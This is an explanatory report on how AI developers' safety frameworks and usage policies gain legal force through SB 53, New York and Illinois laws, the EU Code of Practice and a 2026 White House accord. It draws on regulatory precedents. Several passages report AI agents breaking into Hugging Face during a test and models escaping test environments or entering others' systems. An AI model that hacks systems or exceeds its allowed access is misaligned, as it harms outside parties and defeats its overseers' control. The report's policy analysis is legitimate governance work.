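# How AI developers' safety frameworks and usage policies become part of the law

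## What are safety frameworks and usage policies, and what does codifying them mean?

A safety framework is a document that describes how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems it builds. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the developer's models. Companies published the first safety frameworks in 2023 as voluntary promises. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted laws that require such documents, enforce them or build on them, so a document that a company wrote for itself can now have legal consequences.

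For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to hold back any model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". No statute required OpenAI to keep that promise when the company made it. Since January 2026, however, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only California's Attorney General can bring the case.

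A dispute about the wording arose within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to rate High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of skipping that rating's safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend). OpenAI answered that it needs those safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate for long periods without human direction, and that this model lacked such autonomy. It also conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

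The concession seems fair. In OpenAI's table of risks, the condition about autonomy appears in the column describing the danger. The safeguards column next to it lists protection against misalignment without that condition, though only for "large-scale internal deployment". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Before 2026, a dispute like this mainly threatened OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53 the company could owe the state money depending on how one table cell is read.

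### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It had reached version 3.4 when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled the list in *Published company policies*. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also counted at least twelve, more than double the number a year earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories without a framework in late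 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Most frameworks follow a similar sequence, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is a good example. OpenAI was still using the framework to rate models in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite in August.

The first step is to choose which risks to track. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to qualify. There must be a plausible causal path to harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, in that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and can be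 remedied, however large they grow. OpenAI keeps five other capabilities on a secondary list for further research. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on that list, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information.

OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each tracked risk. The High threshold marks a significant increase in an existing danger, and the Critical threshold marks a new kind of danger.

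| Tracked risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
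| AI self-improvement | Matches the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Evaluations then establish whether a model has crossed a line. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that it has. It can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and bases its final finding on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Safeguards can depend on that judgment. In July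 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model responsible because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Each threshold triggers safeguards. Against malicious users, OpenAI can train a model to refuse, watch for misuse, or restrict access to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it can limit the system's permissions and oversee its actions. At High, these protections must be in place before deployment. At Critical, they must also be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate protection would be. OpenAI first made serious use of that rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to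 the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused work on the model. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The company decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then recommends what to do. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The advisory group can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion, but those experts have no vote.

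OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and can amend it without anyone's permission. One clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite eleven days after its first warning about Astra.

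How firmly these documents bind a company depends on their wording, and much of it is loose. The phrase "sufficiently minimized", for example, has no figure attached. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored only 54 per cent. Frameworks have grown fuller since, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) judged that they had "weak teeth", with numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority sometimes missing.

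### What a usage policy does

Unlike a safety framework, which constrains the developer, a usage policy constrains the people and businesses that use the developer's models. Customers agree to the policy by contract when they open an account, and a business that builds a product on a model generally has to hold its own users to it. The developer can respond to a breach by issuing a warning, restricting access or closing the account, without convening a safety group or holding back a model.

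Usage policies cover a broader and more everyday range of harms than safety frameworks do. A typical policy forbids sexual material involving children, help with weapons, malicious software, fraud, harassment, and covert political influence. It usually also allows some uses only under certain conditions. For instance, legal, medical or financial advice may need a qualified person's involvement, and an automated decision about someone's job or credit may need human review. Few of these harms would approach the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework uses as its measure, but they are the ones an ordinary customer is likely to encounter. The rules about them involve contested judgments about speech, sex, politics and professional authority.

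The two kinds of document overlap. OpenAI relies on monitoring for forbidden uses as one of its safeguards before releasing a High model. A developer can also move a risk from one kind of document to the other. In April 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion, the danger of AI systems manipulating opinion, did not fit its framework's five criteria. It removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other instruments. These include a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its Model Spec, a separate document on how its models should behave.

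Moving persuasion from the framework to a usage policy may be sensible. OpenAI argued that many of the problems of persuasion need society-wide solutions, which holding back a single model would not provide. But while persuasion was in the framework, a sufficiently persuasive model could in principle have been a reason to delay a release, whereas under a usage policy persuasion is a reason to discipline a customer. This change mattered little in 2025 but matters more now. Where a state can fine a developer for departing from its framework, that fine does not cover a risk the developer has moved elsewhere.

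### What codification means

In this report, codification means giving legal effect to a company-written document, or to categories drawn from one. A legislature can do this by statute, and a regulator through an official code of practice. Standards bodies, public purchasers and courts can do it too. The word is also used more loosely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was working on a framework to "codify" its training practices, meaning only that it was writing them down.

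A pending lawsuit shows that the legal effect need not come from a law about AI. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims. If a court accepts them, a company's assurances about its own conduct will have helped define what the law expected of it.

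Every framework reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, of what kind, and to whom. A small number of companies made their first such judgments between 2023 and 2025, for their own purposes and with little evidence. Once a law relies on those judgments, they may set the acceptable risk for everyone, including people who never bought the product and had no say in the drafting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Borrowing from company practice is one way to act early, but the law may then keep a company's judgment after the reasons for it no longer hold.

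How serious that worry is depends on what the law actually fixes, which may be a procedure, a category or a number.

A law that fixes a procedure requires developers to write a framework, test their models and record who decided what, but leaves the content open. This kind of codification fixes the least, though it still determines who writes the first draft and when the checks happen. Early frameworks focused on release. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a statute requiring checks only at release would have required them too late. Two months after the attack, OpenAI was arguing that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training well before release.

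A framework's risk categories determine which harms it covers, and different organisations choose different categories. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice, lists four standing risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These include two of the risks that OpenAI had taken off its main list a few months earlier, nuclear weapons and persuasion. A harm on neither list, such as a gradual loss of jobs, gets no threshold or test, and a developer can comply in full without assessing it.

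Numbers are the most exact of the three and become outdated fastest. They also vary widely between documents. California borrowed OpenAI's procedure but set its own figure. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute, in one incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would exceed that threshold but fall well short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has dealt with the mismatch by keeping two documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an account of how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. That framework acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

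Precise figures make a promise easier to enforce. METR's template suggests a cyber threshold at which a model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A regulator could test for that, but not for a standard like "sufficiently minimized". However, the figure reflects what seemed dangerous in 2025, and a legislature that wrote it into a statute would have to keep revisiting it.

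## How did voluntary promises become legal duties?

AI companies made their first promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them gave the White House a list of voluntary commitments. A little over two years later, California's SB 53 turned some of the industry's promises into legal duties. Each text along the way borrowed from earlier ones.

| Date | Text | What it carried forward | Legal force |
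|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | First in the series | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | The subjects of 2023, plus the safety framework that Anthropic had introduced | Voluntary |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | The framework, with set risk categories | Optional way of meeting binding duties |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | The framework, with a duty to publish and follow it | Binding since January 2026 |
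| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | California's approach | Binding from January 2027 |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | California's approach | Binding from January 2027 |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2023 document listed eight commitments in three pages. Two concerned product safety. Companies would "red-team" their models, meaning that testers would try to make them misbehave, and would share what they learned about dangers with governments and each other. Two more concerned security. Companies would protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy and run, and would reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four covered labels for AI-generated images, public reporting, research on bias and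 privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments, in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any obligations. The September round changed the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

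The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so they accepted from the start that legislation might replace the commitments. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did in the meantime.

### How well did companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues tried to determine from public documents whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

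The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero in that area and none earned full marks. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

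Some of the high scores mean little. The commitment on labelling synthetic audio and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

The low scores are also hard to interpret, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero may have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. This matters most for weight security, where companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Earning a point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

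The public evidence that the promises changed anything is even weaker. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average, and the next eight scored 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what those companies would have done anyway. The study does show that, about a year and a half after the first signatures, an outsider could confirm only around half of what the companies had promised.

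### From Seoul to the statutes

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 restated most of the subjects of the 2023 commitments, from red-teaming to the protection of unreleased weights, as existing good practice. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Three leading developers already had frameworks, so the governments at Seoul were in effect asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

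There is some evidence that frameworks affected what companies did. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. But the companies' frameworks predate the pledge, so this is better evidence that the frameworks affected their conduct than that the pledge did.

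Lawmakers then began using safety frameworks in regulation. Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to a framework with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a company can use the Code to show that it meets binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign has to show this in another way. California, New York and Illinois made the framework itself compulsory. In China, seventeen companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance.

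The framework duties in the state laws concern catastrophic risk, so they leave out much of the 2023 list, including the promises on bias, privacy, children and the labelling of images. The promise on weight security survived in SB 53, which requires a framework to describe how the developer secures its unreleased weights. Developers must now at least explain their practice in the area where the public record was poorest.

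### The case for making promises binding

Supporters of legislation could argue from the compliance record that a company could ignore the 2023 commitments without penalty and still take credit for signing them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that suit each company's line of business and require it to publish evidence, but they do not conclude that the commitments should have been mandatory. A voluntary scheme could include everything they recommend. Poor scores are therefore an argument for verification first, and for legal penalties if companies refuse verification or fail it.

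Competition is a better reason for legal duties, because it puts pressure even on companies that intend to keep their promises. A developer that holds back a model can lose customers to rivals that don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without a clear justification. It also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, as in OpenAI's clause on adjusting its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model. If every company does this, standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

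Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argues that companies can also raise each other's standards. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. He still wants legislation, which suggests he does not expect companies' example alone to be enough.

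A law like SB 53 only partly removes the competitive problem. It stops a developer from quietly ignoring its own framework, but the developer still decides how demanding that framework is, so a cautious company can have stricter legal obligations than a careless one. To remove the advantage of promising less, a legislature would have to set a minimum that applies to all developers.

Legislators also had a practical reason to start from what companies were already doing. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The evidence can then inform later policy. Such a law should add relatively little burden for a developer that already follows its framework. However, the approach depends on the state's ability to check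 companies' claims, and Ziosi acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### The White House returns to promises

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers would voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models. Access would begin a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration did not publish its framework for reviewing the models, and in September a group of advocates called on the President to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

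By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other people's systems. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

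Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control in the text:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
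- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers topics already in the safety frameworks, with a rule about hacking that reflects the incidents of that summer. The other three layers address a gap shown in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

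The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it "aims" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

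Deadlines and outside auditors are improvements on the 2023 White House commitments, which had neither. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. Researchers who applied the method of the 2025 compliance study to the Accord could check whether a company had announced an auditor, but might learn nothing about what the auditor concluded.

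The agreement also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the parties announced no means of enforcing it. A White House task force is following up on the agreement. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

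Opinions differ on whether the Accord is a step towards law or a substitute for it. Its text states that codifying the measures may eventually make sense, much as the 2023 signatories had expected regulation to follow. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks.

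### Did companies accept mild duties to avoid strict ones?

The same history also supports a less flattering explanation, that companies accepted duties modelled on their own practice because the alternative was worse for them. A developer that already has a safety framework loses little when a law requires one, and it can then cite that law to argue against a stricter one.

Several events fit this account. SB 53 came a year after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that much of the industry had opposed. The federal order's 90 days became 30 after the industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision. The companies signed the Accord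 while the President was opposing federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

Companies preferred lighter rules and sometimes got them, but it is unclear whether stricter rules would otherwise have passed. After the veto of SB 1047, the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no Californian law at all, and because Congress was deadlocked, the Accord probably did not displace a statute. Companies have also wanted different things. Amodei has called for a law that would go well beyond SB 53, with mandatory testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. Such a law would also suit Anthropic, which has voluntarily taken first steps in the same direction.

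Avoidance seems to explain the federal record better than it explains the state laws. In Washington, the companies' objections preceded a shorter review, and the Accord has no penalties. In California, legislators had their own reasons for starting from company practice, and they added a fine.

### Promises and duties side by side in December 2026

A large American developer is now subject to both kinds of rule. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already bind it, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. An executive order of December 2025 was meant to curb state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that displacing them generally takes an act of Congress.

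The voluntary texts remain alongside these laws. The Accord and the federal review scheme are the most active. An international text was added in November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by Government.nl, describes the protection of citizens as a "collective responsibility". The Biden administration obtained the 2023 commitments, and nobody formally withdrew them when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI after he left office. The companies promised to keep them only until regulation covered the same issues. SB 53 now covers some of those issues for some of the signatories, so it is unclear which of the promises still apply.

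The two kinds of rule sometimes cover the same conduct. In October the leaders of the White House task force warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated. SB 53 already gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A promise can also become binding if a company writes it into its Californian framework. A developer that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December breaks its promise to the White House but owes no fine under the Accord. It could owe California a penalty if it had included the same promise in its framework. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their newest commitments out of the documents that the law enforces.

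## In what ways can a law rely on rules a company has written?

American and European law uses company or industry texts in six main ways. These ways differ in who can rewrite the text once it has legal force, and in what a company loses by departing from it. Whether a company's promise can be enforced depends on how the law uses the document containing it.

| Mechanism | How the text gains legal force | Who may change it afterwards | What a breach costs |
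|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to write rules and obey them | A statute orders the company to adopt rules and penalises departures from them | The company, in some fields only with an agency's approval | Fines and, occasionally, prison |
| Reference to an outside text | A statute or regulation adopts the text by naming it | Static reference: only the lawmaker. Dynamic reference: the text's author | The penalty for breaking the law that names it |
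| Code or standard as evidence of compliance | Following the text helps to show that a company has met a broader duty | Its drafters, usually with official approval | No automatic penalty, but the company must show compliance another way |
| Liability for false statements | The law forbids misleading claims, including claims about one's own policy | The company, for the future | Court orders, fines or damages |
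| Industry custom in negligence cases | Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care | The industry, by changing its practice, though courts can demand more | Compensation for the people harmed |
| Government contract terms | The supplier and the government agree to them | Both parties, or the supplier alone if the contract allows it | Termination, damages or loss of future work |

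A single law can combine several of these approaches. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to follow its own safety framework and bans it from making false statements about that framework.

### A duty to write rules and obey them

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, they can change a framework without permission, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

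American regulators relied on company-written rules long before AI, sometimes without requiring an official to approve them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes how coal companies write plans for supporting mine roofs and submit them to the federal mine safety agency for approval. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company was sentenced to 60 days in prison for failing to follow an approved plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Oil companies also had to write plans for preventing spills, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. A company could still be fined $5,000 a day for departing from its plan.

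The spill plans are the closer precedent for SB 53, because a company's plan became enforceable before any official had judged it adequate. But an engineer had to certify each plan, and the company had to follow EPA guidelines when writing it.

A company can break its own rules without causing the harm they were meant to prevent. Chrysler paid penalties because some of its cars did not match specifications it had filed to obtain an emissions certificate. It argued that the cars still met federal emission limits, but the court held it to the specifications. By the same logic, a state enforcing a safety framework would need to prove that the developer departed from the text, but not that the model was dangerous.

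### Reference to an outside text

A lawmaker can also adopt someone else's text by naming it in a statute or regulation. Mendelson (2015), in *Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously*, put the number of such references in US federal regulations at nearly 9,500. Many are to standards written by private bodies, on subjects from infant swings to pipelines. Strauss, in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law*, gives the example of federal safety rules that set the colours of workplace caution signs by referring to a standard that employers had to buy.

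A static reference adopts the text as it stood on one date, and US federal agencies normally have to use this kind. The lawmaker keeps control, but the law can become outdated. Mendelson notes that an outdated edition of a standard sometimes costs more than the current one because a regulation still requires it. A dynamic reference adopts each new version automatically, which keeps the law current but lets the company that wrote the text change the law by revising it.

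Even under a static reference, the author of a standard keeps some power over the law. If a private body stops publishing a standard that a regulation requires, companies may be unable to find out what the rule is. Mendelson's *Private control over access to the law* argues that this amounts to repealing the regulation without the public comment that a repeal requires.

The duty in SB 53 works much like a dynamic reference, since the state enforces whichever version of the framework is current. The difference is that the regulated company writes the framework itself.

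### Codes that count as evidence of compliance

Lawmakers often impose a broad duty and let companies use a more detailed code to show they have met it. Following the code is optional in principle, but a company that doesn't follow it has more to prove. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for instance, if an employer fails to follow a relevant approved code, a court treats this as proof of a breach unless the employer shows that it complied in another way. The EU's Code of Practice for AI works similarly but is less strict.

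Such a code is less optional in practice when the alternative is expensive. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that let food processors depart from its recommendations if they could establish scientifically that their own measures were adequate. A small company may find it cheaper to follow the guidance than to produce that evidence. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies can come to see such guidance as binding and so, in practice, lose the flexibility the law gives them.

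### False statements, custom and contracts

The remaining mechanisms give legal effect to texts that companies were not required to write. Under the general law on deceptive trade practices, a company that publishes a policy and then ignores it may have misled its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this principle mainly against companies that broke their privacy promises. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under its basic statute, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 to settle a privacy case, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

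A law against false statements makes a company liable only for what it has said, so this kind of law, too, gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer is also not liable for a false statement it made in good faith if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Negligence law can hold a company to a standard it never promised to meet. Someone who was harmed must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The rest of the industry's practice is evidence of what was reasonable, but it does not settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

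If most frontier developers test for biological risks before release, a developer that does not will have difficulty defending the omission. A court could also find that all developers should have taken a precaution that none of them took. Courts are more cautious about a company's internal rules. Many American courts admit a breach of those rules as evidence but do not let the rules define the duty of care, partly because a company with strict rules would otherwise be worse off than one with none.

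Finally, a government can write a company's policy into a purchase contract, or require suppliers to have one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments make independent audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with stricter requirements for health and defence. A contract needs no new statute and can set stricter terms than the general law. But it binds only the companies that want the government's business, and a later administration can drop the terms. A contract can also restrict the buyer, as when it includes a usage policy that limits what an army may do with a model.

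### When should companies write the rules?

The usual argument for letting companies check their own compliance is that the state cannot inspect everything. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that US regulators monitored only 1 or 2 per cent of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. Companies have more inspectors, who know the equipment and where colleagues might hide a problem. However, a company that is better at finding violations may not be more willing to correct them.

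*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed a way to use a company's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. Each company would write rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak, and it could not approve anything below a minimum set by the legislature. Breaches of the approved rules would be punishable by law. The company would run its own independent inspection unit, and government inspectors would mostly check that unit. The unit's director would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled the unit, and failing to do so would be a crime.

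Ayres and Braithwaite argue that rules written by a company would suit it better than a general regulation, could change faster, and would be easier to enforce. A general rule has to cover every kind of business, so it tends to become very complicated or very vague. Their example is the requirement that company accounts be "true and fair", which prosecutors struggle to apply because accountants disagree about what it means, whereas a company's own accounting rules could be short and exact.

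Ayres and Braithwaite also describe where they expect the model to fail. Small companies cannot support an independent inspection unit, so the state must inspect them directly. Some limits, such as the amount of dust allowed in a coal mine, should be national and non-negotiable. Companies will try to slip favourable wording past the agency, and Ayres and Braithwaite admit they have no satisfactory answer to this, except that companies exploit loopholes in ordinary regulations too.

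SB 53 adopts the duty and penalty that Braithwaite proposed, but not his approval process or his legislated minimum. These omissions weaken the argument that company rules will be easier to enforce. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about ambiguous wording in OpenAI's own framework, and no agency had the power to send that wording back for revision.

Coglianese and Lazer compare three kinds of regulation. A regulator can specify the equipment or method a company must use, the result it must achieve, or the planning it must do. They call the third kind management-based regulation. The case for it is strongest when the regulator cannot easily measure results and when companies differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single method suits them all. Food safety is one of their examples. Inspectors cannot see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the food has shipped,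 and no two processing plants are alike.

What the state then needs to require depends on the company's own incentives. Coglianese and Lazer compare the cost of planning, C, with M, the net gain to the company from carrying out the plan. The company does not know M until it has planned, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M).

| Is planning worthwhile for the company? | Is carrying out the plan worthwhile? | What the state must require |
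|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) is greater than C | Yes: M is positive | Nothing |
| No: E(M) is less than C | Yes: M is positive | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) is greater than C | No: M is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| No: E(M) is less than C | No: M is negative | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relied on the second case. It required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common.

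Requiring companies to carry out their plans can discourage them from planning. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study has an expected value of $100,000, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a safety measure which the regulator will force the company to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not doing the study. So Coglianese and Lazer argue that a law requiring companies to carry out their plans also needs rules on how they plan, and a regulator able to check that they follow those rules.

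Regulators have often lacked that ability. The FDA could inspect fish processors only once a year, and in about half of its visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could not judge whether a plan was well designed. Its two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for.

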